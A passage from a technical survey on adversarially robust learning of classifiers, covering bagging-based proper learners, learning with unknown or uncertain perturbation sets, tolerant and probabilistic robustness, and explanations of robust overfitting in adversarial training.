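The majority vote usually lies outside the class, and some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper robust learner at all. When the projection number κ of the class is finite, binomial bagging can be made proper by replacing the vote with the member of the class that agrees with it wherever fewer than a fraction 1/κ of the classifiers dissent. If this member errs at a witness, at least a fraction 1/κ of the classifiers trained without the example err there too. The counting proof then works with 1/κ in place of 1/2, and Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a sample size of order

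( κ·d·log κ + log(1/δ) ) / ε.

*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) introduced the projection number κ and gave a sample bound for ordinary learning with a factor of κ². With κ = d = 10, ε = δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, the number of examples required falls from about 52,000 under that bound to about 4,700, which is also enough under adversarial attack.

### Why the Gaussian gap remains

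The 2026 theorem that robustness requires no extra data in the worst case is compatible with the Gaussian model, where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy takes on the order of r²√d examples. The Gaussian result concerns a single distribution, whereas the theorem compares the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest one for robust learning, and these need not be the same.

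For halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions, the numbers of examples compare as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Data | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest distribution | d/ε | d/ε |
| Gaussian clouds, σ of order d^(1/4) | 1 | r²√d |
| Hard separated classes with aspect ratio ρ | at most ρ²/ε | d/ε |

For d = 3,072 and ε = 1%, d/ε is about 307,000, while √d is 55. Standard and robust learning are both easy on the Gaussian clouds compared with the worst case, which leaves room for a large gap between them. Strictly, the agnostic rate applies because the clouds overlap, but at σ = 4.8 and r = 0.25 the best halfspace for a ±1 pattern has a robust risk below 10^(−17), so that rate is practically d/ε.

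The worst-case theorem limits how large such gaps can be. If some halfspace is perfectly robust, robust learning needs at most order d/ε samples, whatever the distribution. The separated classes of Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach this bound, so their gap is as large as possible for that d. For halfspaces under norm-bounded attacks, the bound has been known since 2018, because the attack leaves the VC dimension unchanged. The 2026 papers extend it to every hypothesis class and every kind of perturbation.

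Bagging cannot close the Gaussian gap either, since the lower bound there covers every learner, including a vote over RERMs.

Neither rate is informative for the large networks that people train on CIFAR-10. The VC dimension of such a network is at least of the order of its number of weights, usually millions, and there are only 50,000 training images, so a bound of order d/n is above 1 with or without an attacker. The theorem neither predicts nor rules out the large robust generalization gap seen in adversarial training on these images.

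### Has anyone tried bagged adversarial training?

Both learners use RERM as a black box, and adversarial training approximates RERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks as in binomial bagging, and ask whether this would improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting. They report no experiments, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published test of the idea.

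Part of the premise holds in practice. The adversarially trained VGG-19 network of Xiao, Fan and colleagues made almost no robust errors on its CIFAR-10 training images, at least against the attack used for testing, so it was close to a perfect RERM on those images. But each member of a binomial bag would be trained on only half of the images, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls noticeably with less data. The vote would have to make up for this loss before it could improve robust accuracy overall.

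*Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contains the closest earlier experiment. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, bagging combined with adversarial training was more robust than bagging alone. However, the adversarial training used a one-step attack, and bagging without adversarial training outperformed a single adversarially trained network. This is hard to reconcile with later results, in which ordinary networks lose nearly all their accuracy under stronger attacks, so the attacks in this experiment were probably too weak to settle the question.

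Other work combines adversarially trained networks without resampling the data. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) took a majority vote of three networks trained with different defences and reached 57.32% robust accuracy against attacks designed for votes. It attributes the gain to the networks having sufficiently different loss surfaces, which is close to the theory's condition that no single perturbation should fool most members.

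*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) measured something very close to this condition. It trained eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 adversarial training, changing only the random seed, and each reached about 62% robust accuracy. The ensemble answers each query with a randomly chosen member, so the attacker does best by finding the single point that fools the largest fraction of members. Montasser bounds this same fraction for RERMs. With all eight networks, robust accuracy rose by less than 3 points, so for most vulnerable images one perturbation fools most of the networks. Training on different halves of the data might make the networks differ more, but nobody seems to have measured this.

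*Strength in Numbers* (2018) found that an ensemble of small networks was more robust than one larger network, and attributed the advantage to adversarially training the whole ensemble as a single model. This suggests a drawback to training members independently, as binomial bagging does, though independent training lets the runs proceed in parallel.

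## What if the allowed attacks are unknown or the requirement is relaxed?

The optimal learners of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri require the perturbation set of every training example, because RERM has to check all of it. A limit on pixel changes is easy to write down, but it usually stands in for a vaguer set that nobody can write down, such as all images that a person could not tell apart from the original. The optimal rates are also for classifiers that must be correct at every point of U(x), and some applications need less.

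### Learning from successful attacks

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that does not know U and can get information about it only by querying an attack oracle. The oracle takes a classifier and a labelled example (x, y). A perfect oracle either returns a point z in U(x) that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that no such point exists.

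Their simplest method, CycleRobust, uses an online learner, which is a rule that labels inputs one at a time, sees the right label after each and then updates its classifier. The method works as follows:

1. It submits the current classifier to the oracle together with each training example in turn.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified point z for an example (x, y), the online learner updates its classifier on (z, y).
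3. It repeats the pass over the training set until a full pass produces no successful attack.

The final classifier makes no robust errors on the sample, so in the realizable setting the loop carries out RERM without being given U. Adversarial training also feeds attacks back into training, but a gradient step on z does not guarantee that the network then classifies z correctly, and later steps can undo the correction.

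### Why the number of rounds depends on the Littlestone dimension

In the realizable setting, some classifier in F correctly labels every point the oracle can return, so each successful attack is a mistake by the online learner on a sequence that this classifier labels perfectly. The Littlestone dimension of F, lit(F), is the largest number of such mistakes that an opponent can force on the best online learner.

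The formal definition of the Littlestone dimension uses a binary tree. Each node holds an input, and its two branches stand for the labels +1 and −1. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier in F gives the labels along that path. The best online learner keeps the classifiers that fit all the labels so far, and for each new input it predicts the label that would leave the set with the larger Littlestone dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one.

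For example, let F contain the thresholds at the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024. The two training examples are 0, labeled −1, and 1,025, labeled +1. The attacker may move the left example to any whole number below a hidden value s, and the right example to any whole number from s up to 1,025. Only the threshold at s is robust. A learner who knows U knows s, but a learner with only an oracle must search for it. If its threshold is too high, the least helpful attack moves the right example to the point just below the threshold, which reveals only that s is lower. Binary search finds s after at most 10 successful attacks, and the Littlestone dimension of this class is also 10. More data would not help, because the learner already knows both examples.

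Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle, whatever attacks U allows, if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds at arbitrary real numbers have infinite Littlestone dimension, even though their VC dimension is 1, because the search for the threshold may never end. For a finite class, the Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers, so a network architecture with a million 32-bit weights has a Littlestone dimension of at most 32 million.

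The exact number of queries needed is unknown for most classes. For n thresholds, every learner needs a number of queries proportional to log₂ n. For an arbitrary class, the proven minimum grows only like log log lit(F), or about two queries when lit(F) is a million.

CycleRobust needs on the order of (lit(F) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. After each successful attack, the oracle may have to check all of them again, for up to about lit(F) passes. Montasser and colleagues also give a learner whose sample size depends only on d and the dual VC dimension d*, but it may call the oracle on the order of 2^(d²·d*²) · lit(F) times, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For d = d* = 10, the first factor is 2^10,000. Montasser notes that bagging reduces this factor to a polynomial in d and d*, since CycleRobust can serve as the RERM in each bag. With 260 examples, 13 bags and lit(F) = 1,000, the bagged learner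 makes about 3.4 million calls.

The agnostic setting is harder. A method based on weighted majority voting guarantees only that the robust risk is at most twice the best in F, plus ε. Another method comes within ε of the best robust risk, but its bound on oracle calls is exponential in the sample size.

### Attackers that miss

Projected gradient descent is not a perfect oracle, because it can miss errors. The mistake-counting argument still works, since it uses only successful attacks. Suppose an attacker keeps attacking a deployed classifier, and the learner sees the true label after each attack and updates. If some classifier in F withstands all the attacks, at most lit(F) of them will ever succeed, even if the attacker changes methods.

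A developer who wants to finish training before release can run the loop until a classifier survives many attacks in a row. With lit(F) = 10, the loop produces at most 11 different classifiers. If the attacker beats a classifier on more than 5% of examples, that classifier survives 108 fresh examples with probability below e^(−0.05·108), or about 0.45%. The chance that any such classifier among the 11 survives is therefore below 5%, and the loop finds a survivor within 11 × 108 = 1,188 examples.

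This guarantee covers only the fixed attack method used in training. A stronger search over the same U may find errors that the training attack missed. Montasser and colleagues leave open how to guarantee robustness against a family of attack methods, such as all gradient-based attacks.

### When U belongs to a known family

Often the learner knows something about U, for instance that it is a ball of unknown radius. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies learning when U is known only to belong to a given family of perturbation sets. It gives the first positive results for classes of infinite Littlestone dimension, using a perfect attack oracle. It also shows that some classes are learnable without any queries, but only if the classifier may abstain.

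Such knowledge helps, for example, when the possible perturbation sets are nested. Suppose the radius is 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255, and some classifier in F has zero robust risk at the true radius. The learner finds the largest of these radii at which some classifier in F makes no robust errors on the sample, and returns that classifier. This radius is at least the true one, so the classifier is correct on all of U(x) for every training example. The rule is therefore an RERM for the true U, and the bagging learners can use it without attack queries. The perturbation sets in the threshold example are not nested, because a larger s lets the left example move farther and the right example less far. As a result, no classifier is robustly correct for two values of s at once.

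In the agnostic setting, the learner has to find out which radius applies even when the perturbation sets are nested, because the best predictor can change with the radius. On the six points from the first section, no threshold is best at both r = 0.4 and r = 1.2. The threshold at 0 has a robust error of 0 at r = 0.4 and 4/6 at r = 1.2, while the threshold at −0.8 has 2/6 at both radii.

Another approach is to estimate U from data. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) fits a generative model to examples of perturbed data and uses the model's outputs as the perturbation set for training and testing. The resulting networks were more robust to natural corruptions and adversarial attacks. A guarantee for the learned set applies to the real attacker only if the set contains every perturbation that attacker can make.

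### Comparing with a classifier at a larger radius

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced tolerant robust learning in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022). The attacker may move x by up to r, but the learner competes with the best classifier at the slightly larger radius (1 + γ)r. With U and V for the balls of radius r and (1 + γ)r, the learner must output a classifier g such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

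R_U(g; P) ≤ (lowest R_V(f; P) over f in F) + ε.

For r = 8/255 and γ = 1/8, the comparison radius is 9/255. The relaxation is mild if the best robust risk changes little between the two radii. In the six-point example with r = 0.4 and γ = 0.25, however, the best robust error is 0 at radius 0.4 and 1/6 at radius 0.5, so the tolerant guarantee allows an error of 1/6 at radius 0.4, where zero is possible.

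*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simple learner for the realizable case. It runs RERM once at the larger radius to obtain a classifier h, then labels each point z with the majority label that h gives within distance γr of z. This works on the class with hidden points, on which every proper learner fails, because a single point has no weight in the vote.

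For other classes, h may be wrong on a whole region. Let p be the number of input dimensions. The argument for new examples is as follows:

1. If the attacker moves x to z, the ball of radius γr around z lies inside V(x) and fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))^p of its volume.
2. The vote at z can be wrong only if h errs on at least half of the small ball, which is a share η = ½ · (γ/(1 + γ))^p of V(x).
3. By VC theory, V(x) contains a finite set of about d/η points that meets every error region of at least this size, for every classifier in F. If h is right on all these points, the vote is right on all of U(x).
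4. The earlier bound for perturbation sets of k points then applies with k = d/η. RERM needs on the order of d · log k examples, and log k is about log d + p · log(1 + 1/γ).

The finite sets appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct them.

For every radius r, dimension p and upper limit on γ, Ashtiani and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, even with tolerance. They call their own learner "almost proper" because its output is a smoothed member of F.

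The table compares the bounds for d = 10, ε = δ = 0.05, γ = 1/8 and p = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, with hidden constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored. One method in the 2022 paper, perturb-and-smooth, trains on randomly perturbed inputs and takes a vote over a neighbourhood at test time. The other uses sample compression. The paper's bounds use the doubling dimension, which measures how many small balls it takes to cover a larger one. This dimension is proportional to p in ordinary space.

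| Method | Order of the sample size | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth (2022) | d · (1 + 1/γ)^p / ε | over 10^2,900 |
| Compression, agnostic (2022) | p · d · log(1 + 1/γ) / ε² | 27 million |
| One RERM with smoothing (2025) | (d · (log d + p · log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ)) / ε | 1.4 million |
| Bagging, no tolerance (2026) | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε | 260 |

The best robust risk at radius r is never higher than at radius (1 + γ)r, so the 2026 guarantee implies the tolerant guarantee for every γ, with no dependence on p. In the worst case, tolerance therefore reduces the data needed by at most a constant factor. It does reduce the number of training runs, since the 2025 learner calls RERM once, while some classes require d* calls without tolerance. But each of the 2025 learner's predictions takes a vote over many points near the input.

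Tolerance can also reduce the number of samples needed for particular distributions. Suppose some halfspace is perfectly robust to Euclidean attacks of radius (1 + γ)r. Expanding the classes by r leaves a margin of at least γr, so the perceptron of Bhattacharjee and colleagues has a sample bound that does not depend on the dimension. If γ = 0.5 and the expanded data have a diameter of 10r, the aspect ratio is at most 20 and the bound is of order 400/ε. Without tolerance, the hardest separated data in 3,072 dimensions require on the order of 3,072/ε samples.

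### Being right on most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the requirement itself. They fix a distribution over perturbations, such as the uniform distribution on the ball, and count an error at x only if the classifier is wrong on more than a fraction ρ of them:

probabilistic risk of f = Pr [ Pr( f(z) ≠ y ) > ρ ],

where the inner probability is over a random perturbation z of x, and the outer one over (x, y). At ρ = 0 the definition still ignores errors on sets of probability zero, such as single points.

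Their sample-complexity result holds for specially constructed classes. For every threshold ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class for which empirical minimization needs

- on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀)/ε² examples at ρ = 0, and
- on the order of 1/ε² examples for any ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀, as in ordinary learning.

The construction uses about log₂(1/ρ₀) separate balls. Each classifier is wrong on a tiny region in some of these balls, and every combination of balls occurs. At ρ = 0, each combination counts as a different pattern of error. When ρ is above ρ₀, the regions are too small to count, so all the classifiers have the same pattern of error.

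The difference is limited. The construction has only 8 balls for ρ₀ = 1% and 21 for ρ₀ of one in a million. The class also has VC dimension 1, because no two of its classifiers are wrong in the same region. The optimal agnostic rate then implies that an improper learner needs only on the order of 1/ε² examples, for fixed δ, even if it must be right on every perturbation. The extra examples needed at ρ = 0 are due to empirical minimization within the class.

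The relaxation has a larger effect on the lowest achievable error. Consider two Gaussian classes in p dimensions and Euclidean perturbations of length up to r. The worst perturbation moves an input a distance r towards the boundary. A random one points almost entirely along the boundary, and a fraction 1 − ρ of them move the input towards it by at most about r · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√p, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, this is 0.042r. If the class centres lie two standard deviations from the boundary and r is one standard deviation, the lowest errors are:

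| Requirement | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| Right on the unaltered input | 2.3% |
| Right on 99% of perturbations | 2.5% |
| Right on all but one in a million | 2.8% |
| Right on all perturbations | 15.9% |

Robey and colleagues present the vanishing gap as an advantage over worst-case robustness. It also means that, in high dimensions, a linear classifier can satisfy the probabilistic requirement but be hardly more robust to a deliberate attack than an ordinary linear classifier.

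Their experiments show the same thing for neural networks. For each training image, their algorithm draws random perturbations and minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. On CIFAR-10 with radius 8/255, the accuracies were:

| Training | Unaltered images | Right on 99% of perturbations | Under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
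| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistically trained network is the most accurate of the three on randomly perturbed images and nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on unaltered images, but it has almost no accuracy against an attacker who searches for errors. Even one percent of the allowed perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image is about 10^3,778 images, and the attacker needs to find only one that causes an error. The probabilistic requirement suits sensor noise and other changes not chosen to cause errors.

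Part of the probabilistically trained network's advantage on random perturbations comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered images. When a network has to be right on 99% of perturbations, its accuracy is lower than on unaltered images by about 2% with adversarial training and about 6% with probabilistic training. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on seven datasets, with 229 trained models, and found that adversarial training in most cases improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for probabilistic robustness. The probabilistic methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images and had smaller generalization gaps. A hybrid method, which trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of other adversarial examples around it, combined the advantages of both but took longer to train.

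## Why does adversarial training overfit?

The robustness of an adversarially trained network depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at radius 8/255. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes over the training set. Shortly after the first drop, the robust test error fell to 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the robust training error was still falling. Networks trained without adversarial examples rarely show this effect, which the paper calls robust overfitting, so practitioners usually train them for as long as they can.

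Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on all four datasets they tried. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet) and an ℓ2 radius of 128/255 on the three smaller datasets.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack: lowest error | ℓ∞ attack: error at the end | ℓ2 attack: lowest error | ℓ2 attack: error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
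| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The ImageNet runs continued training published networks, and the ℓ∞ error fluctuated by about nine points at the end, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

### Remedies and model size

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch (one pass over the training set) with the lowest robust error. Early stopping accounts for much of the progress researchers had attributed to better algorithms. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances ordinary and robust error, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% using the same architecture and attack.

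Choosing the epoch by its test error makes the result look slightly too good. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 training images and chose the epoch by the error on those. For a ResNet-18, a smaller network, this gave 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best epoch on the test set. They then tried other remedies on the same network:

| Method | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
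| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and they had to be combined with it because the error varied widely from epoch to epoch. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother error curves, but the error still rose late in training and its minimum was higher.

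Excess capacity doesn't explain the effect either. When Rice and colleagues widened the network, the lowest robust test error kept falling, while the error at the end of training rose and then fell. At every width, the final network was worse than the best one from earlier in training. We therefore need to explain why longer training hurts when a larger network helps. Rademacher bounds cannot explain this by themselves because they do not include training time.

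### The worst-case loss is not smooth

Algorithmic stability does take training time into account. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, applied it to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one example at a time. Let α be the step size, T the number of steps and L the largest slope of the loss with respect to the weights. For a convex loss the argument is:

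1. Run the same training on two samples of n examples that differ in one example, and follow the distance between the two sets of weights.
2. With probability 1/n a step uses the example that differs. The distance then grows by at most 2Lα.
3. All other steps use the same example in both runs. If the loss is smooth and α is small, such a step does not increase the distance.
4. The worst-case loss is not smooth. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to the opposite side of the ball, which makes the gradient jump by up to J = 2·L_x·r. Here L_x limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. Each shared step can then add αJ to the distance.
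5. After T steps the expected distance is at most αT(J + 2L/n), and the expected robust generalization gap, measured in loss, is at most L times that.

Without an attacker, J is 0 and only the term that shrinks with n remains. With an attacker, the bound on the gap has an extra term that grows with every step, while the bound on the training loss improves more and more slowly, so the sum of the two bounds is smallest at some number of steps. For example, with L = 1, α = 0.01, n = 50,000 and an initial distance of 1 from the best weights, the best time to stop is after about 15,800 steps if J = 0 and about 1,000 if J = 0.01. Averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound on the gap and leaves the bound on the training loss unchanged.

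Xiao and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with a fixed learning rate and radii from 2/255 to 10/255. Late in training, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as the bound suggests. The pattern does not continue beyond 10/255. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured a drop from the best to the last epoch of 5.3 points at radius 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. As a share of peak accuracy, the drop stayed between 10% and 12%.

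The bound also stays large even with unlimited data, because the term with J does not shrink as n grows. For a fixed number of steps, however, the true gap tends to zero because the weights stay in a bounded region. Xiao and colleagues prove that the distance between the weights can grow in proportion to J·α·√T for some convex losses, but this does not show that the test error grows. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) replaces the worst case over samples with an average, so its bounds depend on the data distribution. Neither analysis describes what the network learns in the late epochs.

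### Memorizing the training points

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from the fact that adversarially trained networks are much more accurate on unaltered new images than on attacked ones. They describe a classifier with the same gap. It gives the training label in the ball of radius r around each training point and copies an ordinary, non-robust classifier elsewhere. If the classes are more than 2r apart, balls of opposite classes do not overlap, so the classifier's robust training error is zero. On new images, it is as accurate and as vulnerable to attack as the ordinary classifier.

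A network can represent this classifier with on the order of N·d extra weights, up to logarithmic factors, for N training points with d coordinates each. For CIFAR-10, N·d is about 154 million, but fewer weights can be enough. The largest network that Li and Li trained on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet with about 46 million weights, reached 99.57% robust accuracy on its training images. For some distributions, any network with low robust error on new data needs a number of weights exponential in d. Memorizing the training data can therefore take far fewer weights than generalizing robustly, but this does not prove that training will lead to memorization.

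Li and Li prove that it does in a simplified model. Each input consists of several patches. One patch holds a signal vector whose sign is the label, and the others hold random noise. A two-layer network learns from these inputs by gradient descent, with an attack that can weaken the signal but cannot alter the noise. Training goes through three phases:

1. The network's response to the signal grows quickly, until the network classifies unaltered inputs correctly.
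2. This growth stalls, because the attack leaves only a small part of the signal and the network's activation function raises its input to a power. With a cube, a tenth of the signal contributes only a thousandth as much.
3. The loss on attacked training points is still high, so gradient descent fits the noise patches of each training point instead, until the network classifies all of them robustly.

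The noise in a new input is unrelated to the noise in the training set. Once the attack has weakened the signal, the network's answer is therefore close to a random guess, and the robust test error is at least 1/2 minus a vanishing term. In a simulation with 20 training examples, robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on new data, while ordinary test accuracy was 98.5%. The perfect training accuracy shows memorization, but much of the robust test error was unavoidable because the attack radius equaled the length of the signal. The attacker could erase the signal completely, so no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy.

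Experiments on real images suggest that the memorization is concentrated on certain examples. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) trained 60 networks per architecture, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. With ResNet-18, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. The number was 8,979 for a small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so mislabelling alone doesn't explain the errors.

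Lee and Chung also varied how strongly training pushes a network to fit these images. In adversarial distillation, a network learns to match a robust "teacher" network's probabilities instead of fixed labels. A teacher that is uncertain about the hard images puts little pressure on the network to memorize them. Overfitting decreased when the teacher was a copy of the same network from its most robust epoch, and worsened when the teacher was a copy from the last epoch. Such interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation within one training run, although the two teachers may also differ in other ways.

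Their theorem is further from practice because it assumes a network that cannot detect the signal in the hard examples at all, and it allows only on the order of log d such examples, about eight for CIFAR-10's dimension. In that model, a few hard examples are enough to ruin robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise concludes that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorization, and that a larger radius makes them harder to learn.

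### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that the network also loses useful features shared between classes late in training. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps rule out a frog but also raises the score for the wrong vehicle. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on such features.

To test this, Wei and colleagues computed how much each internal feature contributes to the correct class's score on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class, compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity, and added up the positive similarities. The results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 were:

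| Epoch | Shared-feature score | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The score fell in the same way on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attacks, and in a small vision transformer. The score doesn't determine robustness by itself, though, since the last epoch has a much lower score than epoch 10 but a higher robust accuracy. A falling score could also be a side effect of memorization.

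A model with three classes shows why the loss penalizes shared features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. All features have mean μ and standard deviation σ when present. The loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, after an ℓ∞ attack of radius r, plus a penalty on the squared weights. The weight on a class's own feature that minimizes the average loss is proportional to μ − 2r. A shared feature separates a class from only one of the other two, so the loss depends on the weaker of the class's two shared features, which on average is σ/√π below μ. The best weight on shared features is therefore proportional to μ − σ/√π − 2r, or zero if that is negative. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the weight on shared features reaches zero at r = 0.36, while the weight on a class's own feature stays positive up to r = 0.5.

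Wei and colleagues prove that, under attack, shared features still help to distinguish the correct class from any given rival. Softer labels, which give some probability to the other classes, raise the radius at which the weight on shared features drops to zero. However, the model minimizes the average loss over the whole distribution, so there is no training sample to overfit. The analysis shows that the loss and the robust error can favour different features, but it doesn't explain why the test error rises only after a certain epoch.

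### When adversarial training does worse than ordinary training

Early stopping is based on the assumption that adversarial training helps up to some point. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows that, with little data, adversarial training can give a higher robust error than ordinary training when attacks directly target the information that identifies the class, such as a sticker over part of an object.

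In their linear model, the first coordinate of the input is +6 or −6, depending on the label, and the other 999 are standard Gaussian noise. The attacker can move only the first coordinate, by up to 4.5, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate is perfectly robust. With 50 training examples, the noise coordinates alone can separate the classes with a margin of about √(999/50) = 4.5. The maximum-margin classifier, to which gradient descent converges, weights the signal and the noise in proportion to the margins they offer. The error formula of Clarysse and colleagues then gives approximately:

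| Training | Margin from the signal | Margin from the noise | Robust error at radius 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 4.5 | 2% |
| Adversarial, radius 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 31% |

Adversarial training reduces the margin available from the signal, so the classifier relies more on noise that happens to fit the sample. Clarysse and colleagues prove that the robust error increases steadily with the training radius whenever there are fewer examples than noise coordinates. Li and Li's network fits noise for a similar reason.

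The effect also appeared in experiments. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with 2 × 2 black squares, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of the data and a lower one on larger subsets. On photographs of birds with altered lighting, adversarial training was worse with fewer than about 200 images, and the effect persisted with early stopping. These results do not carry over to small pixel changes spread over a whole image, which are usually not aligned with the signal.

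### When overfitting is harmless

A network can fit its training set almost perfectly and still be robust on test data. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, if the classes are well separated and the attack is small enough, infinitely many large networks have both almost no robust training error and low robust test error. This is an existence result, so it doesn't show that training finds such a network.

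Results about training itself came first for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extended them to a simplified vision transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to weight the patches of an image. In their data, one patch holds a signal of length ‖μ‖ and the others hold Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The outcome depends on the attack radius τ per patch:

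| Attack radius τ | Behaviour of attention | Data needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to order ‖μ‖/log(layer width) | Learns almost as in ordinary training | N·SNR² at least a constant | Low robust training loss and test error |
| Moderate, up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖ | Stays uniform, so the model is in effect linear | N·SNR² at least of order 1/(target training loss) | The same, with more training steps |
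| At least ‖μ‖ | Any behaviour | No amount is enough | Robust test error of at least 25% for every classifier |

In the small and moderate regimes, the robust test error is at most exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²), where C is a constant, d is the dimension of a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the length of the attack and ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal. An attack half as long as the signal reduces the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack. If the bound without an attack is e^(−20), the robust bound is e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

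This does not contradict the theorem of Li and Li. The share of the signal that survives their attack goes to zero as the dimension grows, and their activation function shrinks it further. The value layer in the transformer model instead responds linearly. Every training example in the transformer model also contains the same learnable signal, so none are like the ones Lee and Chung found.

In simulations with 2 to 22 training examples, Zhang and colleagues found that the boundary between success and failure depended on N·SNR², as predicted. They found the same pattern on real images with added Gaussian noise, using an attack whose basic radius was 5% of the signal length. These experiments support the theory's conditions but don't show that overfitting is harmless on ordinary photographs. Label noise also changes the result. Hao and Zhang showed in 2024 that linear regression models that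 fit noisy labels become steep functions, so small perturbations to the input can change their outputs a lot.

### Training on fresh examples only

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, removes memorization by drawing a new example at every training step. He derives equations that predict the whole learning curve of ℓ2 adversarial training when the dimension is large, for models that depend on the input through one weighted sum ⟨w,x⟩.

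For least squares, the worst attack of radius r turns the loss (y − ⟨w,x⟩)² into (|y − ⟨w,x⟩| + r‖w‖)². Expanding the square gives a term r²‖w‖², which penalizes large weights, and a mixed term whose effect changes as the error shrinks. Sabelli proves that, for a single Gaussian class, the risk evolves, up to constants, like that of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and weight penalty that adapt during training.

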